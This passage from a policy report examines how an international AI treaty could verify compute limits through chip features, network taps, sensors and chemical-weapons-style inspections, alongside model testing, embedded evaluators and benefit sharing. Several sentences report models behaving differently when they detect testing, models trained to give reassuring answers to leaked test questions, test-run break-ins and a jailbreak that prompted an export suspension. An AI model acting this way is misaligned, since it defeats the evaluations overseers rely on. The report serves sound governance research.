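Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts to compare six layers of verification. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, network taps and external sensors. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so an agency using several would have a backup if one failed.

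They conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that a cheater could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. External devices look like the best way to monitor existing chips if governments can tolerate some error, and on-chip features could later be more exact. The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, though nobody knows how reliable they would be against a small group of loyal staff. AI projects currently involve many people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, but AI systems may take over much of their work.

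Scher and Thiergart are similarly cautious. They expect many methods of identifying what a chip is being used for to fail against a determined state. But they think verification is probably feasible, even if governments need it very soon, provided political will is strong and inspectors get enough access.

### Can an inspector trust the hardware?

A Chinese inspector would have little reason to believe a report signed by an American-designed chip, and an American inspector would have little reason to believe one signed by a Huawei chip, because the designer or factory could have added a secret way to disable the reporting. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by another Oxford Martin team, which found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

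The usual response is to make the checking device separate and simple. Rivals could agree on a published design, watch its manufacture and take random samples apart. The gateway design goes further by having each side check the other's components. This answers much of the objection for network traffic, but not for snapshots, which still come from the AI chip.

A state also has physical possession of its chips, and Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's protections. But he argues that most such attacks leave physical damage, which inspectors would find by examining randomly chosen chips. That seems reasonable for crude attacks, but inspectors might miss the best work of a national intelligence agency. Seals and cameras would help, as they do at nuclear plants. They would also protect current probes, which are useless if someone can move them to a different cable.

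The third difficulty is that many existing chips lack the features that attestation and snapshots need. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing ten million would cost $300 billion. An agency could avoid most of this expense by fitting probes, taps and bandwidth limits around old chips, or by waiting for the chips to become obsolete. Waiting is risky because better algorithms make old chips more useful for training every year.

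### How soon the methods could be ready

Published estimates of time and money are few, and most cover a first working version rather than equipment for the world's data centres.

| Method | What it still needs | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training records and re-running | A test that forged records can't pass, and trusted clusters | About 232 inspectors to sample ten million chips; no date for the test |
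| Attestation | Chips that can resist attacks by a state | $120 billion to replace four million chips |
| Network gateway | A working device and attempts to defeat it | A small team of engineers for a few months to build a demonstration |
| Bandwidth limits | Access to sites and constant monitoring of cables | Minor changes to existing technology; no date |
| External sensors | Tests on large clusters, and perhaps one sensor per chip | Millions of devices; no price |
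| FlexHEG | A secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure | Less than two years to design and test one version |

The FlexHEG estimate comes from Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues noted that there was still no tamper-resistant way to send developers' own chip readings to an inspector. That year's experiments with current probes are encouraging, but governments shouldn't sign a treaty that relies on the probes until someone has tested them on thousands of chips against people trying to defeat them.

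In the meantime, an agency could station inspectors near data centres to count chips, watch the cameras, trace every cable and compare the day's job list with what the machines appeared to be doing. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Allowing five staff for each post, keeping five inspectors on duty day and night at each of the world's ten largest data centres would take roughly 250 people, which is close to the size of the IAEA's inspectorate.

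Inspectors could enforce a bandwidth limit fairly well with these methods. But they would struggle to find a secret job among thousands of legitimate ones unless they could also read the job logs and some of the code. Developers would object to this access much more strongly than to a probe on a power cable.

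## Inspecting sites and models while protecting secrets

Since 1997, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have had to check private chemical plants without exposing trade secrets, so the convention's rules are a good guide to how AI inspectors could read a developer's logs and code.

### A routine visit, from notice to report

The OPCW gives the host government at least 48 hours' notice before a routine visit to plants that handle the riskier commercial chemicals, and at least 120 hours for most others. An AI developer could use that time to stop a forbidden job and delete the evidence. Routine AI visits would therefore work much better if the agency already held hashes of the logs, because the hashes would expose any later change.

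The notice also names the inspectors. Governments can reject people on the OPCW's list in advance, but not once the OPCW has announced a visit. The IAEA has less protection, and in September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Nationality would be a particular problem for an AI agency, because a large share of the people who understand frontier training are American or Chinese. Developers would worry less about inspectors from third countries, but those inspectors might miss more.

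On arrival, the team takes a tour, settles an inspection plan, examines the plant and reads its records, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Government escorts stay with the inspectors. In a guide for escorts, India's National Authority CWC tells them to protect the plant's confidential information and clear up ambiguities.

Inspectors would check the chips and training records at a data centre. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors at a developer's offices check that it runs only authorised code and uses the safeguards it promised, and interview key staff about security and safety. A developer could evade these inspections by doing the work in an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer.

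AI inspectors would take log entries much as chemical inspectors take samples, but a small sample of logs is unlikely to include a rare event. Anthropic found three break-ins among more than 141,000 test runs. An inspector who read 1,000 of those logs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one, and would have needed to read about 89,000 for a 95% chance. Inspectors therefore need to run their own search software over all the logs.

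Chemical inspectors give the host their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The host later sees the full report and can attach comments, but can't delete findings.

### Challenge inspections

In a challenge inspection, unlike a routine one, inspectors can visit any site, declared or not. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls this the convention's most significant provision.

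| | Routine visit to a riskier commercial plant | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The OPCW selects a declared plant | A member names a site and a suspected violation |
| Notice | 48 hours before inspectors reach the plant | 12 hours before they reach the country |
| Entry | On arrival | Up to 108 hours after they reach the country |
| Maximum length | 96 hours | 84 hours |
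| Right to stop it | None, if the visit follows the rules | Three-quarters of the council can vote to stop it |

The accused state can therefore have five days before anyone gets inside. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the site's exits and search departing vehicles. This would help against a government that tried to remove 10,000 chips, which would fill about 1,250 servers. It would do little against someone carrying a model out on a portable drive or deleting the logs. An AI treaty would need to require the accused state to preserve logs from the moment of the accusation and admit inspectors within hours.

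Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had never used its challenge inspection procedure by 2024, although the United States and Cuba have both accused others of violations. An accuser risks exposing its intelligence sources, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. According to a technical note from the OPCW (2025), members asked its staff to improve their readiness for such inspections. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell how much. An AI agency could require a few short-notice visits each year, so that a visit wouldn't have to begin with an accusation.

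### Managed access and information barriers

Managed access lets a host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. During a challenge inspection, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it refuses access to something, it must try to resolve the suspicion of a violation another way.

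Some of these rules would make an AI inspection useless, because they let the host cover its computers and log them off. An AI treaty would need a list of things the host can never hide, such as chip identifiers, network cables and the total computing used by each job. The host could still cover customers' names and the contents of their work.

Random selection works only if the host can't exclude rooms. Suppose a developer hides a forbidden cluster in 4 of a data centre's 40 rooms. Inspectors who choose ten rooms at random have about a 70% chance of entering at least one of them. If the developer can declare four rooms off limits, the inspectors' chance falls to zero.

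An information barrier goes further by taking a secret measurement and showing the inspector only whether it passes. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one between 1996 and 2002 to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the shape of the parts inside. A detector in a shielded box would measure the radiation, and a processor would compare the readings with agreed limits. For example, it would check whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 and whether the plutonium exceeded an agreed mass. The inspector would see only a green or red light.

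The host needs to know that the box leaks no secrets, and the inspector needs to know that nobody has rigged its green light. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart.

At a data centre, the box could be an isolated computer running a program that both sides have read. It would take in the full job logs and report only whether any job exceeded the FLOP limit and how many chip-hours were unexplained. The result would be only as reliable as the logs, so inspectors would still need the technical checks on what the chips were doing.

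Secrets are harder to protect in a developer's offices, because an inspector who hears an engineer explain a training method can't forget it. The agency could restrict interviews to agreed subjects and bar inspectors from working for a rival for some years afterwards. But it should not let managers sit in, since employees would be unlikely to report a violation in front of them.

### The fight over biological inspections

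From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The American drug industry objected in particular to the routine visits, because they could expose production methods and valuable strains. Strains, like model weights, are easy to copy, because a thief could grow more from a tiny sample.

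When the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, its negotiators argued that it would put both proprietary information and security secrets at risk and still fail to catch cheaters. These arguments partly conflict, since limiting inspectors' access protects secrets but makes cheating easier. Both could still be true of a badly designed inspection, because equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, and an inspector might learn a company's methods without learning its intentions.

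American chemical companies had been more willing to accept inspection. They helped shape the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied for its ratification. AI negotiators would do well to involve developers early and run trial inspections before agreeing on a text.

Governments also have reason to fear leaks. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. China would probably cite that case if an AI agency proposed sending American inspectors to Chinese data centres.

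### Testing a model

Inspectors can examine a model in several ways, and the more useful ones expose more of the developer's secrets.

| Access | What inspectors can learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| The product that customers use | Whether safeguards stop ordinary misuse | Very little |
| The model with its safeguards switched off | What it could do for someone who got past them | Misuse of the unprotected model |
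| Earlier versions and training records | How dangerous abilities or habits developed | Its training methods |
| The weights, with permission to modify them | What a thief could make the model do | The model itself |

If the developer runs the test at its own site, the weights stay there, but inspectors have to trust that they are seeing the right model. Inspectors could instead take the weights away, but the developer would then have to trust their security. A compromise is to run the test at the developer's site on sealed computers that both sides have checked, and to compare the hash of the weights with that of the declared model.

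Inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that saw them beforehand could train its model to give reassuring answers, and some questions about biological weapons are dangerous to circulate. Confidential computing, which Britain's AI Security Institute has tried with Anthropic, could hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the inspectors, if its security holds.

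A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it can't. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, inspectors can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At that limit, a model performing a million tasks a day would still fail about 1,000 times a day, and this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit group that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes from earlier work with OpenAI that models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A clean result should therefore never be the only reason to certify a model.

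### Testing by the British and American governments

Britain's AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before release. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the legally non-binding agreements that gave it access to the two companies' models before and after release. The centre can test open-weight models without an agreement, as it did in 2025 with models from China's DeepSeek.

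The British institute's access began to look insecure in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute early access, though it had given access to similar American bodies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director said no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

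The administration dropped this request in October, and on the 12th Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. But when reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

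### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can follow a model through training and talk to the people building it. In principle this would solve a large problem with ordinary testing, which is that it usually begins when the model is nearly finished.

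Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says both companies entered the negotiations wanting strict control over what evaluators could publish. Proposals to prevent leaks included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the details. A month later OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the limits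 on contact with staff.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it hasn't pre-approved |
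| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential facts, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is better than silence but tells readers only that something is missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

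Anthropic's terms are closer to what an AI agency would need, but they exclude model architecture. An inspector enforcing a FLOP limit may need to know the architecture to calculate how many operations a training run used. An information barrier could do that calculation without revealing the architecture.

These arrangements are useful practice, but another government could not rely on them. The companies choose the evaluators and negotiate the scope, and no treaty obliges them to continue. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American group's report on an American company, and neither programme covers Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is also no settled way to pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity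 over five years. Together that averages roughly twice the IAEA's yearly safeguards spending, but evaluation funded by the company being evaluated is not independent of it.

Amodei has also called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such a law would fix some of these weaknesses inside the United States. Foreign governments would still need a right to check the results, perhaps by choosing some of the tests and sending their own observers.

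### Military and classified AI

Armed forces have the strongest reasons to keep inspectors out. A test of a military model could reveal its targets, its weaknesses or the intelligence in its training data.

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear weapons 18 times a year, even though both intended to keep those weapons. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed, so even this narrow access depended on political relations.

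An AI agency could similarly count the chips at a military data centre without learning what they are used for. The treaty would have to limit the number of exempt chips as well as make each country declare them. With 3,000 exempt H100s, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take more than two and a half years, but a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take only about ten days. An exemption of this size might be tolerable under a high compute threshold but would make a low one ineffective. The armed forces of the United States and China would probably ask for far more chips.

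Inspectors could also examine a commercial model before its developer handed it to the military. They would learn what the original model could do, but the military could then fine-tune it with little extra computing. Neither side could rule out dangerous modifications without testing the other's military version, and neither is likely to allow that soon.

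## Choosing which benefits to share and on what conditions

A government that admits foreign inspectors to its data centres gives up some secrecy, and perhaps the option of building frontier AI itself. Whether any benefit makes up for that depends on what the government wants from AI.

### Three motives that favour different benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives behind calls for sharing. The development motive is to raise incomes and improve services in poorer countries, which might otherwise get AI's benefits late or not at all. The self-determination motive is to let more countries build, adopt and regulate AI as their people see fit. The diplomatic motive is to win allies, customers or signatures on a safety agreement.

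A health ministry interested in development should want money, cheap services and applications that run on an ordinary phone. A science ministry that wants self-determination should prefer chips, trained engineers and open-weight models, because these remain useful even if the supplier later stops sharing. A supplier with diplomatic aims will prefer to host the models itself, so that it can withdraw access. A shorter summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis, also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, adds that money is the most flexible benefit but may not give a country any more say over AI.

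These motives conflict most over dependence, which a supplier may welcome as a source of influence but a recipient that wants self-determination is trying to escape. An AI agency would use benefits diplomatically, to get states to accept inspection, but many of those states would have other motives for joining. O'Keefe would let each recipient choose from a menu that includes subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved inference capacity, training and cash.

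### What each option involves

Chips and data centres give a country the most freedom. Its developers can train models or run services for hospitals, and local firms can earn money building and operating the site. Dennis and colleagues think building and operating data centres is a more realistic way into the industry than making chips, which takes huge amounts of capital and expertise. But a data centre needs steady power, fast connections and skilled staff. If the recipient breaks the rules, the supplier can refuse further deliveries, but the chips already in the country will keep working.

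With hosted computing time, the chips stay in the supplier's data centre or in a pool that several countries pay for, as European states jointly fund the physics laboratory CERN. Developers elsewhere use the chips over the internet at a subsidised price. The host can change or end an allocation at any time and can check whether a job appears to be training a risky model.

Far more people can use a finished model, since they need only a device and an internet connection. Price is still an obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which is at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Internet access is a bigger obstacle. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of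 the world's people lack reliable access, and that only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

Open-weight models have no subscription fee, although someone still has to pay for the chips that run them, and developers can adapt them freely. For these reasons, India's national AI programme makes them a core part of its plans.

Training programmes create skills that no supplier can withdraw, but the people who learn them may leave. Only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. A programme that ignored local jobs could train staff for American companies. Adapting AI to local needs requires data as well as skills. The Canadian developer Cohere, for example, collected text in dozens of languages that most models handle poorly.

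Defensive tools include models that find security flaws or detect disease outbreaks. Suppliers gain from sharing them because cyberattacks and diseases cross borders. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. AI tools are harder to share safely, since thieves could use the same model that helps a hospital find its security flaws. To address this risk, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies in April 2026, so that organisations had time to strengthen their defences, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

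Developers could also share profits. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal by O'Keefe and others, they would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies might sign because the promise costs them nothing until profits pass the threshold, but that might take years. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns and intended the excess to go to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors.

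A development fund would pool contributions from governments and companies to pay for projects. It could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, so its income would rise if AI made those companies much richer. The fund's main weakness is its reliance on donors. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

The table draws on the analysis by Dennis and colleagues, but the ratings are rough judgements.

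| Option | Cost to supplier or donor | Who gains first | What the recipient needs | Revocable? | Can anyone monitor its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | High, mostly at the start | Local developers and builders | Power, cooling, networks, engineers | Only future deliveries and support | Yes, with inspections |
| Hosted computing time | Medium to high, and continuing | Local developers | A good connection and technical skills | Yes | Partly, from job records |
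| Model access through an interface | Grows with use | Anyone online | A device and a connection | Yes | Yes, but this exposes users' questions |
| Open weights | Low, apart from lost sales | Developers with chips | Chips and engineers | No | Hardly at all |
| Training and local adaptation | Low to medium | Students and speakers of neglected languages | Teachers, data, local jobs | Only future courses | Courses yes, later use of skills no |
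| Defensive tools | Low to medium | Hospitals, utilities, health agencies | Security or health staff | Yes, if the supplier hosts them | Yes, if the supplier hosts them |
| Share of profits | Depends on profits | Whoever receives the payments | A trusted way to pay people | Only future payments | Yes, by auditing |
| Development fund | Set by donors | The projects it chooses | Honest administration | Only unspent grants | Yes, by auditing |

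The options that give a country the most independence are the hardest to withdraw, so negotiators will have to combine several. Many options also depend on others. A university needs engineers to make much use of free computing time, and people in a village without a signal can't use a free chatbot. For most low-income members, a sensible package would probably start with internet connections, hosted models and training, and add chips later.

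### What 1% would provide

Supporters of sharing often speak of giving away a small percentage. A worked example shows roughly what that means for each person. It assumes that:

- 25 low-income member states have 700 million people between them, which is also about the number of people worldwide whom Dennis and colleagues count as living in extreme poverty
- a leading developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and gives 1% of it to these states
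- a large data centre has 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, as in the leak estimate by Cankaya and colleagues, and gives 1% of its capacity
- the shared chips run at full speed day and night, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word.

The revenue figure is a round number chosen for the example. For scale, News Anyway, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX alone $1.25 billion a month. Each extra $10 billion of revenue would add about 14 cents per person a year.

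| What is shared | Total | Spread over 700 million people | Concentrated on fewer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | $500 million a year | 71 cents each a year | About 2.1 million subscriptions at $20 a month |
| 1% of capacity | 2,000 chips producing 4 million tokens a second | About 490 tokens each a day, or 370 words | About 350,000 tokens a day for each of a million people |

Seventy-one cents is about 0.06% of $1,145, the highest average income a country could have and still be in the World Bank's low-income group. As cash, it would change almost nobody's life. Spent on a leading model at an early 2025 price that Dennis and colleagues give, it would let each person send about 40,000 tokens and receive 40,000 back each year.

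However, $500 million a year is substantial as public money. Equal shares would give each of the 25 states $20 million, while the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund averages well under €1 million per country. Equal shares would also favour small countries. A state with one million people would get $20 per person, and one with 100 million would get 20 cents. Negotiators would have to decide whether to divide the money by state, by population or by need.

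The computing looks more useful than the cash, since 370 words a day is enough for a short answer about a crop or a child's fever. But the estimate is generous, because the largest models may produce far fewer tokens per chip and many languages use more tokens per word than English. If only 37% of the 700 million people were online, each of those users could have about 1,000 words a day, and the other 441 million would get nothing directly.

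One developer's 1% could therefore finance a serious public programme, but it would not give every citizen a noticeable income. The example uses revenue, which matters because a developer that spends more than it earns could promise 1% of its profits and owe nothing.

### A benefit that one government can switch off

A government that gives up its own AI programme needs to know that the replacement will keep working. The 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave other countries a reason to doubt that it would.

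On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that American customers also lost access because Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality.

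The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what technical changes it had made. Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the more powerful model, only to vetted American organisations,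 according to News Anyway.

The suspension was short, and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so it shows much less than a complete cut-off would. But foreign customers had no warning, and their access depended on talks between an American company and the American government. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that the EU said the decision showed its need for "technological sovereignty", and that Canada's leader warned about relying on a few powerful US firms.

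European researchers disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the order came from the government. The trade threats are therefore the important part of Röttger's plan, but most low-income countries have none to make.

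An AI treaty could give member countries some protection against being cut off. Supplier governments could promise not to cut off a member unless the agency's board found a violation, and they could deposit money that they would lose if they broke the promise. The agency would need better customer records than Anthropic had, so that it could suspend one country without shutting out everyone else.

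The agency could also keep a reserve, modelled on the IAEA's uranium bank. It might work as follows:

1. Developers in at least two countries deposit copies of their models' weights in a data centre that the agency controls. They replace the models every six months, perhaps with versions one generation behind their best.
2. A member can use the reserve if a supplier cuts it off for any reason other than a violation found by the board.
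3. The member must have an inspection agreement in force and no open dispute about its compliance.
4. It pays the normal price, so that nobody uses the reserve just to save money.
5. Access lasts for up to a year and goes first to hospitals, power companies and other essential services, while the member finds another supplier.

A reserve of 2,000 H100s would cost about $80 million at $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server. That is about half of what donors gave the uranium bank. Unlike low-enriched uranium, which can be stored for a long time, chips become obsolete. Replacing them every four years would bring the total hardware cost to about $400 million over 20 years if prices stayed the same, excluding electricity and staff.

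Export law is a harder problem because an order like the one in June would probably stop an American developer from updating its deposit, and the US government might claim that the order also covered the copy already in the reserve. The treaty would have to exempt the reserve from export controls in advance. Supplier governments would want an exception for models that turn out to be dangerous. The agency could allow this exception on the condition that an older, safer model replaced the dangerous one, much as Anthropic's customers could fall back on its other models in June.

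Open-weight models would be a useful backup because no government can recall them. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, quoted in The Decoder, warns against counting on companies to keep publishing weights.

The reserve would protect members against a sudden loss, but they would still depend on others for every new generation of AI. That may be acceptable to a country that never had a frontier programme. It would be a poor deal for France or the United Arab Emirates, where companies are trying to build one, and China would have almost no reason to accept it. These countries would probably want some control over how the leading models are developed and used, and a supplier will be much less willing to share that control than to share access.

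### What governments and companies have offered

Actual offers have been much smaller than the plans. The sums below come from Dennis and colleagues.

| Source | Sum | What the sum represents |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | £80 million (about $100 million) | Commitment to programmes for AI-driven development in Africa |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Pledge for training and wider access |
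| US Export-Import Bank, January 2020 to September 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Approved financing for buyers of American AI |
| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 in Kenya, 2024 | $1 billion | A wider digital investment that includes an innovation laboratory |

These are promises, investments and approved financing, so they don't show how much recipients received. The two public pledges total at most $200 million, and less if some of the American money is counted twice. $200 million is two-fifths of what 1% of the example developer's revenue would provide in a single year. The Export-Import Bank's financing must be spent on American products, so it benefits American exporters as well as buyers.

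The AI summits have produced a larger proposal but not yet a comparable public programme. Anne Bouverot, who led the French summit, supported a €500 million fund, which would roughly equal one year of the 1% contribution.

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China lists shared benefits as a principle and promises poorer countries help with AI infrastructure and access to AI products, though Dennis and colleagues give no sum for this help. China could provide it through its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps on the easier terms that O'Keefe warns about.

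The UN has mostly provided forums and small programmes for using AI in development. Dennis and colleagues suggest the UN's Global Dialogue as a place to negotiate something larger. Governments could use the next session, in May 2027, to say which benefits they would accept inspections in exchange for.

The US administration wants other countries to use American AI, but in 2026 it also restricted the newest models. NDTV Profit reports that in June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Ghaffary and Eastland add that the administration approved the partners. The United States could make an offer of access more convincing by stating which models the offer covers and who can suspend it.

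### Whether markets will spread the benefits anyway

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that a sharing programme may be a waste of effort if companies will sell AI everywhere. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times. ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states and some conflict areas of Ukraine, and prices were falling quickly. Most people also don't need to train a model to benefit from one.

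Markets do less for people who are poor, who are offline, or who speak a language with little online text. In early 2025, sending a million tokens to one leading model and receiving a million back cost about $18. That was 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices per token have been falling for years, which weakens this argument, but lower prices don't help people without electricity.

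The restrictions of 2026 also weaken the objection, because companies may want to sell their best models everywhere but their government won't let them. Last year's models can then spread through markets while the newest go to approved customers at home.

If members can buy a benefit without accepting inspections, an AI agency can't use it to persuade them to accept inspections, and threatening to withdraw it won't work. Ordinary chatbot subscriptions, for example, would be popular but would give members very little reason to comply. The agency should therefore concentrate on what markets supply badly, such as rural connections, local-language data, defensive tools and a guarantee against being cut off.

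### When a condition becomes coercion

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They compare it to foreign aid, which rivals use to win influence, and warn that "sharing" may hide dependency. Earlier benefit-sharing schemes give this view some support. Poorer countries have let foreign scientists use their genetic resources, such as samples for pandemic research, but have usually not received the resulting products in return.

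An AI supplier could attach conditions unrelated to safety. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a recipient that must use only the supplier's cloud services. A supplier could also threaten to withdraw a hospital's software over a UN vote. Recipients that had planned around the benefit might then be worse off than if they had never accepted it.

An agency can reduce this danger but not remove it. The treaty could list all the conditions, limit them to AI rules, and forbid suppliers from adding their own. The board, rather than the supplier, would decide whether a member had broken a rule, and essential services would keep their access during any suspension. Help with electricity, internet connections and basic health tools could come without any AI conditions. These protections would also reduce the leverage that the benefits provide against a government that cheats, which is reasonable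 if few governments would join otherwise.

A ban on building competing models is the hardest condition to judge. Dennis and colleagues cite it as one that could keep a recipient dependent, but a treaty may have to include it to prevent dangerous training runs. The fairest test is whether the suppliers accept the same ban. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would bind the United States and China to the same limit as everyone else. Recipients would be right to call the ban coercion if the leading countries kept training larger models while telling others to stop.

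Recipients could get better terms by negotiating together. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might lead, because it was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and AI companies want to grow there. A group that included such a large market could demand supply guarantees that Kenya or Ethiopia could not get alone. But India might use its position to get a better deal for itself, so smaller countries would want the guarantees written into the treaty before they relied on India's help.

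## Where monitoring and sharing conflict

India is also the best-known case of a country using shared technology to build a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. It then extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, calling the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The IAEA did not inspect CIRUS, because the deal with Canada predated the agency and did not provide for its inspections.

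An AI agency could repeat the mistake. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may give more people access to dangerous systems and make competition between developers less safe.

### How far aid spreads a dangerous capability

Researchers disagree about whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested statistically whether civilian nuclear deals make weapons more likely. For a companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, he compiled more than 2,000 such deals signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor, makes a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them.

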